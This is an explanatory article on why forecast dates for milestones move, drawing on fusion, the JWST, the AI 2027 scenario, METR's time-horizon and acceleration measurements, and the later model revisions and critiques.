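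A forecast date also tends to move later while the milestone has not arrived. Under the uniform forecast for 2026 to 2036, there is a 90% chance that the milestone doesn't arrive in the first year, which moves the expected date half a year later. There is a 10% chance that it arrives that year, on average four and a half years earlier than expected. Weighted by their probabilities, the two shifts again cancel out.

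For date forecasts, however, Lewis also identifies an opposite effect. When a forecast has a long late tail, events will usually turn out close to the most likely scenario, so ordinary evidence should tend to move the mean earlier, towards the mode, with a small chance of a large move later. An AI forecaster in 2025 should have expected waiting to push the date later and news of progress roughly on the expected path to pull it earlier. If you know only that someone's date moved later four times in a row, you can't tell whether they should have predicted those moves.

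The exact balance holds for probabilities and means, but not for medians, which most people publish. With a constant hazard of 0.1 a year, the median starts at 6.9 years. A year later, its average value is 7.2 years from the start, counting the cases where the milestone has arrived. The argument also requires the rare large jumps to occur sometimes, so a forecaster with fifty drifting forecasts and no jumps has a problem.

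Yudkowsky is also partly right, because the forecasts of people who are slow to accept evidence drift too, so a long drift is some evidence of slowness. Lewis suggests distinguishing slow updating from reasonable drift by checking calibration, meaning whether events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. If someone's first forecasts are well calibrated but their later ones are increasingly underconfident, they are probably updating too slowly. Like most formal tests of revisions, this check requires a record across many questions, which a single disputed milestone cannot provide.

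### Predicted date against date of prediction

Project managers track changes in expected dates with a simple chart called *milestone trend analysis*. The horizontal axis shows the date of each report, and the vertical axis shows when the manager then expected to reach the milestone. In Toolshero's *Milestone Trend Analysis (MTA)*, a flat line means the project is going as planned. microTOOL's *What is a Milestone Trend Analysis?* treats a rising line as a warning of delay and a falling line as a sign of spare time or cautious planning.

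A line at 45 degrees means the milestone is always forecast to be the same length of time away. For a forecast of an uncertain event, the rule about hazard rates shows which lines can result solely from the milestone not having arrived yet.

| Line on the chart | Time still to go | What waiting alone would require |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | Shrinks by more than a year per year | Impossible |
| Flat | Shrinks by a year per year | No chance of arrival yet |
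| Rising at less than 45 degrees | Shrinks slowly | A higher hazard at the median date than today |
| 45 degrees | Stays the same | The same hazard at both dates |
| Steeper than 45 degrees | Grows | A lower hazard at the median date, or serious doubt that the milestone will ever arrive |

If a forecaster thought the milestone had a real chance of arriving this year and it didn't, the line of forecast dates should rise, so a rising line is therefore not always a warning. In that case, a flat line means that evidence of faster progress has offset the effect of the milestone not arriving.

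The James Webb Space Telescope's planned launch date slipped 14 years between 1997 and 2021, an average of about seven months a year. The wiki page *2014* on explain xkcd, about the webcomic strip with that number, lists a planned launch in 2007 as of 1997 and in 2011 as of 2003. The telescope launched on 25 December 2021, as Astronomy's *Dec. 21, 2021* (2025) recounts.

Waiting explains almost none of that slippage, even though it is close to the drift of the uniform forecast. Nobody in 2003 thought that the telescope might launch that year, so its failure to do so was not evidence of anything. Waiting also produces a smooth drift, whereas the dates in GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021), a report by the US government's audit office, moved in steps. The launch slipped by only eight months between September 2011 and September 2017, then by another 21 months in the next nine, after assembly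 revealed technical problems and poor workmanship.

These dates also weren't medians. According to GAO, when NASA analysed its plan to launch in March 2021, it found only a 12% chance of meeting that date. A plan with odds that low will usually slip, even if everyone reasons well.

Fusion power is the best-known milestone that is "always 30 years away". In February 1968, the researcher David Rose predicted that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might take another 20 to 30 years to reach the grid, as quoted in Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*. Repeating a median forecast of 30 years would be rational if fusion had a constant hazard of about 2.3% a year. Someone who believed that in 1968 would have seen a 26% chance of still waiting in 2026, so the wait is not strong evidence against the forecast. But if a forecaster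 keeps giving a median of one year, as some have about driverless cars, the chance of ten such years without arrival is about one in a thousand under a constant hazard.

But Rose was describing a programme in which development came first and power later. A forecaster who expects that sequence gives fusion almost no chance of arriving in the next few years, so its absence in those years should barely move the date. If the date still moves a year later every year, either the programme is running late or the original estimate was too optimistic.

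The record is also less regular than the joke. In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) fitted trends to 45 published remarks from 1985 to 2022. They concluded that fusion was 19.3 years away thirty years earlier, 28.3 years away twenty years earlier, 27.8 years away ten years earlier, and 17.8 years away at the time of writing. Those figures give arrival dates of roughly 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041, so the expected date slipped by about 19 years in the first decade, about 10 in the second and hardly at all in the third. These are weak data, since different people made the remarks and some were only repeating the joke, which the paper counted as a forecast.

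The plasma physicist Peter Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, remembers the predicted date slipping even faster. The reactor was said to be 10 years away when the research programmes were 10 years old, and 20 years away when they were 20 years old. A rational forecaster would say almost the same thing if they had no idea of the yearly chance of success and initially treated every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* years of failure, the chance that the next *m* years also fail is *(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)*, so the forecaster's median is *n + 1* years away. The wait grows because each failure is evidence that the yearly chance is low. But people running a research programme should know more than how many years it has lasted, and Turchi suspects that optimism and enthusiasm drove the predictions. He also notes that electric rocket propulsion was once the subject of the same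 joke, and hundreds of spacecraft now use it.

The official start date for ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, has moved repeatedly. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that the start was planned for 2019 as of 2011, 2020 as of 2012, 2025 as of 2016 and 2034 as of 2024. It was therefore eight years away in 2011 and ten years away in 2024. The last move partly reflects a change of milestone. ITER (2024) describes the start planned for 2025 as a brief, low-energy test, while the one planned for 2034 uses a more complete machine and leads into 27 months of research. The first use of deuterium–tritium fuel, which appears in both plans, moved only from 2035 to 2039, or half a year for each year between the plans. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) has since added evidence beyond the passage of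 time, reporting that the sixth of the reactor core's nine sections was in place almost six months early.

By the same reasoning, waiting can explain only part of the change in the AI 2027 case. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026. Under a constant hazard, waiting would have added nine months. It should have added less for him, because he thought 2027 was the most likely year and so presumably saw a lower hazard in 2025 than at his median date. Something else must explain at least a year and three-quarters of the move. His dates moved earlier during 2026, so whatever moved them also had to outweigh the effect of waiting.

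## How far early evidence about pace should move the date

Measurements of progress can move a forecast much more than the passage of time alone does. They can show that the milestone is nearer or farther than the forecaster thought, or that the field is approaching it faster or slower. These two kinds of evidence affect the date differently.

### Speed and distance

In the simplest case, *time to go = distance left ÷ speed*.

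Suppose AI systems can complete tasks that take a person five hours, and a forecaster assumes the milestone will arrive when they can complete tasks that take a working month, or 167 hours. The time horizon must then double log₂(167 ÷ 5), or about 5.1, times. If it doubles every 7 months, that will take 35 months.

New data then give a doubling time of 4.5 months, at which the wait would be 23 months. The forecaster should weigh this against the earlier 7-month estimate, which also rested on evidence. If the two deserve equal weight, the doubling time is 5.75 months and the wait is 29 months, so the date should move by six months instead of twelve.

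A standard alternative to equal weighting is to weight each estimate by one over the square of its standard error. If the new estimate has twice the error of the old one, it gets a fifth of the total weight, which gives a doubling time of 6.5 months and a wait of 33 months. With equal weights, averaging the two speeds instead of the two doubling times shortens the wait from 29 months to 28.

Even a precise measurement of recent speed can be a poor guide to future speed. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's measurements, reports that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A forecaster who agrees should use the fast rate for a year or so and a slower one after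 that.

Evidence about distance has a one-time effect on the date. If a new model unexpectedly reaches ten hours instead of five, one fewer doubling remains and the milestone moves seven months earlier. Later milestones on the same trend also move seven months earlier, whereas a change of pace moves distant milestones more than near ones. If the forecaster instead decides that the milestone needs 500 hours, the distance grows by 1.6 doublings, which moves the date 11 months later.

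The AI 2027 group had estimated that METR's time horizon doubled every 5.5 months. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, partly because METR had revised its set of tasks. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he requires for an Automated Coder from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new pace, and the faster pace brings his date forward another month and a half for each remaining doubling. Lifland's date moved about as far as Kokotajlo's, although the group's April post doesn't list a lower threshold among his reasons, so the faster pace probably accounts for much of the change.

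In August, Lifland and colleagues did a similar calculation with a different measure, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that this factor was 2, that its excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The excess therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

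### Stretching the calendar

A scenario such as *AI 2027* predicts a whole sequence of events, and a reader can check how quickly the early ones arrive. *Rescaling* keeps the sequence and stretches or shrinks its calendar by a single factor:

*new date = start + planned interval ÷ pace multiplier*

The *pace multiplier* is the speed of actual progress divided by the predicted speed. If an event planned for month 4 arrives in month 5, the multiplier is 0.8. At that pace, an event planned for month 21 should arrive in month 26, five months late, because the delay grows in proportion to the planned time.

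*AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and AI research in its scenario starts to accelerate sharply around January 2027, in month 21. If progress runs at 0.65 times the scenario's pace, the acceleration would start in month 32, December 2027. At 0.75 it would start in month 28, August 2027, and at 0.60 in month 35, March 2028.

These dates roughly match those that Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated themselves. In February 2026, they calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, the climb from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives around month 33, which rescales to month 51, or July 2029. In August, Kokotajlo calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the predicted pace and in early 2028 at 60%. The mid-2027 date is a month or two earlier than the formula gives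 for month 21, but the difference would disappear if he had counted from slightly earlier in the scenario.

The formula assumes that progress will stay as slow as it has been, but ten months of slow progress don't prove that it will. By February 2026, the end of those ten months, a pace of 0.65 had brought the world to month 6.5 of the scenario, leaving 14.5 scenario months before month 21. If progress then ran at the predicted speed, the event would be delayed only by the time already lost and would arrive in month 24 or 25 instead of month 32. A forecaster who gave the scenario's speed and the observed speed equal weight would use a pace of 0.825 for the rest and get month 28.

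Rescaling also doesn't change the kind of date a forecast gives. The dates in *AI 2027* were close to its authors' mode, so stretching its calendar doesn't produce a new median. Lifland and Kokotajlo's rescaled dates were earlier than their February medians.

### How the authors graded the scenario

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that progress on the quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. For example, AI agents marketed as personal assistants had appeared but struggled to find wide use, and coding agents were working more independently.

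The numbers varied much more than a single figure suggests.

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | Best score 74.5% |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Path from the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the pace of the intended path |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
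| Speed-up of AI software research from AI | Steady growth from the start | Well behind, at about 17% of the prediction |
| Computing power | Continued growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |

SWE-bench Verified scores rose by about a fifth as much as predicted, which was one of the largest misses. Respondents to a survey about AI progress in 2025 were also too optimistic about the benchmark, though by less. They predicted 88% by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. OpenAI's valuation took six months to make a gain that the scenario had expected in two. The largest shortfall in the table was in the speed-up of AI research, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start.

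Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no leading company had conducted a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They were very unsure because companies disclose so little.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and estimated that reality was moving at 70–90% of its pace, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. The biggest quantitative error was now in the forecast of public attention to AI. A survey showed attention barely growing, although they suspected they had chosen a poor measure. They also marked down the scenario's account of mid-2026, in which the Chinese government consolidates its AI projects and makes computing power a high priority, because as far as they knew, neither had happened.

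### Choices that change the pace multiplier

The method of averaging made a large difference. In February, averaging within each category, such as benchmarks or computing power, and then across categories gave 58–66%, depending on the type of average. Averaging over individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For an event planned for month 21, the choice of method shifts the date by almost a year.

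| Way of combining the February results | Pace | New date |
|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest result | 0.58 | April 2028 |
| Authors' headline figure | 0.65 | December 2027 |
| By prediction, mean | 0.75 | August 2027 |
| By prediction, median | 0.84 | May 2027 |

Suppose a scenario has six predictions about data centres, all on schedule, and one about how much AI helps researchers, running at a fifth of the predicted speed. The average pace is 0.89 times the predicted speed if each prediction counts equally, and 0.60 times if each of the two categories does. Counting predictions equally lets a topic dominate just because the scenario has many predictions about it. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, which is reasonable, although this weighting may give OpenAI's valuation too much influence.

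Neither average measures how fast the milestone itself is approaching. An Automated Coder depends on what AI can do for software engineers, and a company could be worth $500 billion without having one. If the milestone needs several things at once, the slowest may determine the date.

The August score also dropped old predictions, including those about benchmarks for mid-2025 and computing for late 2025. This makes sense for measuring the current speed of progress. But measuring how accurate *AI 2027* was requires a separate score that keeps the old predictions, because the benchmark ones included one of the scenario's worst misses.

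Dropping items also makes the two gradings hard to compare. By July 2026, month 15 of the scenario, preliminary analysis had raised the authors' estimate from 65% to about 75%. Taken literally, the world moved from month 6.5 to month 11.25 in five months, which is almost the predicted speed. That would matter to a forecaster, but some of the rise may come from the change in what the authors were measuring.

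The measured pace of progress on the time horizon depends heavily on which forecast line is used for comparison. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported two figures. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the path their April 2025 model was meant to show, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line they published, which contained an error. Used alone to rescale an event forecast for month 21, these figures give month 20 and month 32. The corrected path is better for forecasting, since a plotting mistake shouldn't affect anyone's beliefs about AI. But what the group told the public in April 2025 should be judged against the published line, even though that gives the lower score.

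### When one factor is enough

Multiplying the whole schedule by a single factor works when whatever slowed the early stages will slow the later ones in the same proportion. If a road crew lays 65 metres a day instead of 100 because it has too few workers, and the shortage will last, the whole road will take about 1.5 times as long.

A single factor could still fit AI progress, even though AI increasingly helps to build its successors. Suppose that progress at capability level *x* has speed *p × f(x)*, where *f* includes any help from AI and *p* is the pace multiplier. If *p* is the same at every level, passing through a series of levels takes *(1 ÷ p) × ∫ dx ÷ f(x)*, so the whole calendar stretches by a factor of *1 ÷ p*.

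Rescaling a forecast to match the early pace gives the wrong date if AI speeds up research more or less than predicted. Suppose a forecast has 24 equal steps. The first 12 are expected to take a month each, then AI doubles the speed and the last 12 take half a month each, for a total of 18 months. Researchers actually complete nine steps in the first year, which is 0.75 of the predicted pace, and dividing 18 months by 0.75 gives a new total of 24. But those nine steps came before AI was any help, so they aren't evidence of how much it will help later. If AI later triples the researchers' actual pace, the total is about 21 months. If it adds only a quarter, the total is about 29.

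A single factor can also fail because some inputs change on their own schedules. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers to slow. When they adjusted for this with their model, the period from coding automation to superintelligence moved from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030. Slower growth in these inputs could slow progress in 2028 without having affected it in 2025.

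### An early date and a late date can move in opposite directions

Rescaling with one factor moves every date the same way, but real evidence can move different dates in different ways. Ryan Greenblatt revised his forecast for AI that can fully automate AI research and development in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

| Chance of full automation | January 2025 | August 2025 |
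|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| By the start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

Greenblatt lowered the early figure even though progress had sped up. METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. But at the start of the year he had thought much faster progress was quite plausible, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and doing much larger training runs. AI systems might by then have been completing eight-hour tasks half the time, but they weren't, and none of the year's models had made a very large jump. Progress was faster than the old trend but slower than in futures where automation comes by 2029.

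For the next two years he expected a doubling time of about 170 days, close to the midpoint between the 2025 rate and the historical one. At that speed, AI systems would need another four years to complete month-long benchmark tasks 80% of the time. He gave this only about a 25% chance of happening by the start of 2028. After that, he thought fully automating research engineering would probably take more than a year, and automating all AI research might then take another three months to a year and a half.

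Greenblatt's largest disagreements with Kokotajlo were also about how fast AI would progress and how far it had to go. Kokotajlo saw about a 35% chance that time horizons would accelerate enough to double, on average, twice as fast as Greenblatt expected. Greenblatt put that chance at 10–15%. He also expected a longer gap between month-long tasks and automated research engineering, with a median of around two years.

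Greenblatt thought there was a reasonable case that the same data should have raised his figure for 2033, since continued fast progress made it less likely that AI would level off soon after GPT-4. But he judged that the disappointing lack of a surge outweighed this.

The same evidence can make an early date less likely and a later date more likely. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a surge that brings the milestone by 2029, 40% to steady progress that brings it by 2033, and 40% to a stall that delays it past 2033. A year of steady progress follows. The forecaster had considered such a year 20% likely if a surge was coming, 80% likely if progress was going to stay steady, and 40% likely if a stall was coming. By Bayes' rule, the chances become about 8% for a surge, 62% for steady progress and 31% for a stall. The chance of arrival by 2029 therefore falls from 20%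 to about 8%, while the chance of arrival by 2033 rises from 60% to about 69%.

Greenblatt's numbers moved partly in this direction. He raised his probability of arrival between 2029 and 2033 from 25% to 30%, even though he lowered his probability of arrival by 2033. A reader who saw only a later median would miss the increase.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

By late 2026, METR was trying to measure the feedback directly. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. On 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

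The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. Scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure for overall progress were nearer 1.3 or 3.

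That range allows very different dates. A milestone that is 24 months away at the historical speed is 18 months away at 1.3 times that speed, 12 months at twice the speed and 8 months at three times. News reports tended to leave out the range. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), for example, opened with a pace of around twice that of a year ago.

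Some of the uncertainty comes from the choice of baseline. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began growing almost twice as fast in April 2024. METR's "historical" period starts a month before that, so a doubling relative to that period means twice an already fast rate. A forecaster whose dates assume the slower growth of 2022 and 2023 would have to revise them by more.

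The estimate also depends on which models METR includes. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when METR included recent internal models. He thought that with public models alone, someone could still argue that Anthropic's Mythos model had caused a single jump and that the rate had otherwise stayed the same.

A one-time jump in progress and a lasting increase in its rate affect later dates very differently. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, is named for the size of the model's lead over the previous trend. A one-time jump of that size brings every later milestone about six months nearer, while a lasting doubling of speed halves the remaining wait. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at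 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted the data well. On that view, the lasting acceleration is real but smaller than METR's headline figure.

METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and that other causes were probably more important in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

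According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check what was redacted, so they have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement as well as its graph.

A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up of researchers' work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of this project, explains why. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the reasoning has three steps:

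1. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If compute growth doesn't speed up, methods must improve about two to three times as fast for AI to account for the doubling.
2. Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace requires still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

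The last figure is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported informally, and far above the twofold speed-up of software engineers that Kokotajlo had assumed in August. If 10 replaces 2 in his August formula, the excess has to grow from 9 to 19, which takes just over one doubling, or about five months. The comparison is rough, because Cotra's figure covers all research labour and his covered coding. But it shows how a new estimate of where AI stands today can bring a date much nearer, even if the forecaster doesn't assume faster growth.

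### From METR's figure to a new date

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published their revised forecast, which started from a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Adding 80% of METR's extra 0.9 to 1 gives 1.72, about the same figure.

This speed-up had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model, and it came five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. By this measure, the world had reached month 24 of the scenario in month 19, a pace of about 1.26. Only three months earlier, the August grading had put overall progress at 70–90%. In February, AI's help with research had been the measure furthest behind. No single pace factor could have described the scenario's record on both counts.

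The February 2027 median for a Superhuman AI Researcher came from the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. Adding the requirement of a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 moved the dates later. Most of the futures that reached 1.7 in November had risen faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months, so the second condition selected futures with the same level of AI assistance but slower growth.

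They compared these results with several simpler methods.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste, meaning its judgement about which experiments to try | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much AI contributes to research per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
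| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

All the authors concluded that 2027 was likely. The five methods aren't independent, since most draw on evidence from the same company. But some of them reach 2027 without any further acceleration, so the revised forecast doesn't depend entirely on an intelligence explosion.

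The February date deserves less trust than the others because it comes from keeping only futures with a speed-up of 1.7, which treats an uncertain estimate as exact. Suppose a model produces 400 futures with a speed-up of 1.2 and 40 with a speed-up of 1.7. If METR is five times as likely to report its figure when the true value is 1.7 as when it is 1.2, the 40 faster futures should together get half as much weight as the 400 slower ones, which a strict filter would discard. Allowing for measurement error would tend to give a later date, although independent evidence of acceleration would move it earlier.

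METR's figure surprised some forecasters more than others because their expectations differed. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15–1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz had expected fast acceleration and made only minor changes. He argued that much of the evidence had been available for months, including an estimate of at least 1.5 that Anthropic had published about six weeks earlier. After the AI 2027 group's revision, Mowshowitz still put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

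### Faster arrival and faster progress afterwards

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks METR's report bears on two questions that people tend to merge. The first is how soon AI will fully automate AI research, and the second is whether progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updates strongly on the first question, because AI now seems closer to full automation than he had thought and seems to be approaching it faster.

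His update on the second is moderate. He divides the feedback loop into three stages and asks what the report shows about each.

- **More capable AI provides more research labour.** This link looks much stronger than he had thought, because about two years' worth of ordinary progress on the index produced a large increase in labour.
- **More labour increases the total research effort.** He makes only a small update here. Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view of compute as a bottleneck. But compute could still cap the acceleration at several times today's pace, and the report doesn't test that.
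- **More research effort produces more capable AI.** This looks a bit stronger, because some of the recent acceleration seems to have come from progress simply being easier than expected.

Forecasters who accept that progress is faster still need to update their forecasts, even if they doubt that AI caused the acceleration. They should usually conclude that research effort yields more than they thought, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew faster.

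Evidence on Davidson's first question moves the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher, while evidence on the second changes the gap between that milestone and superintelligence. A forecaster could therefore reasonably bring the first date forward by two years and shorten the gap only slightly. Davidson is less confident of an intelligence explosion than he takes the AI 2027 group to be, and considers the question still open. Even without one, he expects full automation to make AI progress much faster.

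## Separating new evidence from changes of model, measure, milestone or condition

A new forecast date often reflects several changes at once. New data may have come in, a reader may have found a bug, and the forecaster may have redefined the milestone. The size of the revision then doesn't show how much the forecaster has learned about the world unless we know how much each change moved the date.

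Eight causes cover most revisions.

| Cause | How to measure its share |
|---|---|
| Time passed | Rule out the dates that have gone by and change nothing else |
| New observations | Run the old model on the new data |
| Re-measured past data | Replace the old measurements with new ones of the same things, leaving out later events |
| Corrected errors | Fix the bug in the old model and rerun it on the old data |
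| Replaced model | Run the new model on the old data |
| Changed judgements | Put the new guesses into the old model, one by one |
| Changed milestone | Use one model to date both milestones |
| Changed condition | Calculate the forecast with and without the condition |

Forecasters seldom publish the two most useful runs. Running the old model on the new data gives the date they would have forecast if only the data had changed, and running the new model on the old data gives the date they would have forecast originally if they had used the new model. If the first date is close to the old forecast and the second is close to the new one, the revision came mostly from the change of model.

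### The order of the changes

Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone is 10 doublings away at six months each, or 60 months, then revises this to 8 doublings at four months each, or 32 months. The date has moved 28 months earlier, but how many of those months the reader attributes to each change depends on which change they apply first.

| Cause | Months saved if distance changes first | Months saved if pace changes first | Average |
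|---|---|---|---|
| Two fewer doublings | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Two months less per doubling | 16 | 20 | 18 |
| Total | 28 | 28 | 28 |

Removing two doublings saves twelve months if each takes six months, but eight if each takes four. The saving attributed to each change therefore depends on which change is applied first, and neither order is more correct. Averaging over both orders divides the four-month difference equally between the two changes, and their shares still add up to the total. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It works for any number of causes, but the work grows quickly. Five causes have 120 possible orders and need 32 runs of the model.

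In January 2026, for example, METR changed both the tasks and the software it uses to measure time horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 model, in minutes, for each of the four combinations of old or new tasks and old or new software.

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 94 | 116 |
| New software | 78 | 119 |

Changing the software before the tasks lowers the estimate by 16 minutes, while changing it after the tasks raises the estimate by 3. Averaged over the two orders, the software accounts for a drop of 6.5 minutes and the tasks for a gain of 31.5, which together make the 25-minute increase. Random variation between runs also affects these numbers, and the averaging doesn't remove it.

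When inputs to a forecast depend on each other, it is better to treat them as a single cause of a revision than to change them one at a time. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo tried replacing the faster-than-exponential growth of time horizons in his forecast with ordinary exponential growth. With his other inputs fixed, this delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder (AC) by five years, to 2034. Setting the doubling time to about four months then moved it earlier, to 2030. But he doubted that he should have kept the required time horizon fixed, because changing the curve also changed what he took a time horizon to mean.

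### titotal's critique of the original model

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. One version of that model extended METR's time-horizon trend to the level that the forecasters associated with a superhuman coder. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published that December, rejected most of the objections but conceded several mistakes.

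titotal's main objection was to the 45% weight they gave to faster-than-exponential growth. In that version of the future, each doubling takes a fixed fraction *d* of the effort of the one before. If effort translates directly into time and the first doubling takes *T* months, infinitely many doublings take

*T + Td + Td² + … = T ÷ (1 − d)*

With the model's values of 4.5 months and 0.9, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so a system that could only do 15-nanosecond tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could do 15-minute tasks.

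The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easy a doubling is depends on what AI can already do. That answers the objection to the curve, but it also means these two inputs shouldn't be varied independently. They defended faster-than-exponential growth by arguing that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible, exponential growth must eventually give way to something faster. They accepted that many curves fit the past data and that their original case for this one was underdeveloped, but they now thought 45% had been too low.

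titotal's most productive test was to run the model backwards and compare its output with the past. For earlier years, it showed AI assistance making research slower than it would have been with no AI at all. The authors traced this to a bug. They had estimated that AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.1 and that a superhuman coder would raise this to 8.5. The model had to fill in the values between, and the code did so by treating the whole factor as growing exponentially, which gives √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06 at the halfway point. Lifland had meant only the excess over 1 to grow that way, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. The model had therefore been assuming far too much help from AI in the middle years.

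Fixing this bug alone delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. The forecasters also made changes suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of their own. Together, the changes moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

titotal also pointed out that a time-horizon graph the authors had been sharing didn't come from their model. They agreed that they should have used a real model path or labelled the line more clearly. Later they found that the line itself was wrong. They had meant each doubling of the time horizon to be 15% easier than the last, but the code applied the 15% to each doubling of its logarithm. The mistaken line was higher in 2025 than the model's central path, so when they cited new results as support for their forecast, they were comparing them with a line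 that was harder to match.

The two sides still disagree about what such a model is good for. titotal thinks people shouldn't base major decisions on a model without a strong theoretical basis or a record of matching data, and declined to offer an alternative. The authors think intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. Correcting the model moved its median by 27 months, which supports some of titotal's caution because it shows the original median was not very secure. But Lifland had allowed for such mistakes by setting his own median later than the model's.

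The later dates don't show that the authors accepted titotal's main objection. Giving more weight to faster-than-exponential growth would, by itself, have moved their dates earlier, but the repairs moved them later by a larger amount.

### The new model of December 2025

At the end of December the group released a new model. It ran this model and the original *AI 2027* model, which still had the bug that titotal found, on Lifland's median parameters and compared the results. The original model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder with faster-than-exponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth. The new one gave December 2031, which is three and a quarter to five years later. The AI Futures Project divided the five-year figure roughly as follows.

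| Change | Delay | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| New values for parameters, mostly about time-horizon growth | 1 year | 0.6 years from new observations, the rest mostly judgement |
| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years | Corrected errors and changed judgement |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year | Changed judgement about the inputs |
| Computing power for experiments as a limit on progress | 1 year | Replaced model |

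Only 0.6 years, about an eighth of the total, came from observing that AI had progressed more slowly than expected. That figure is debatable because it is based on the time horizon at an 80% success rate and leaves out a strong result for Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% rate. The group acknowledges that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

The two-year item has three causes. In the old model, software progress never got harder as researchers used up the easy ideas, an assumption nobody in the group had noticed. The model also included too much help from AI in the years before full automation. About half of that excess came from the bug that titotal found, and the rest came from an optimistic choice about how the help would grow. A reader could reasonably call the unnoticed assumption and the bug errors, and the optimistic choice a judgement.

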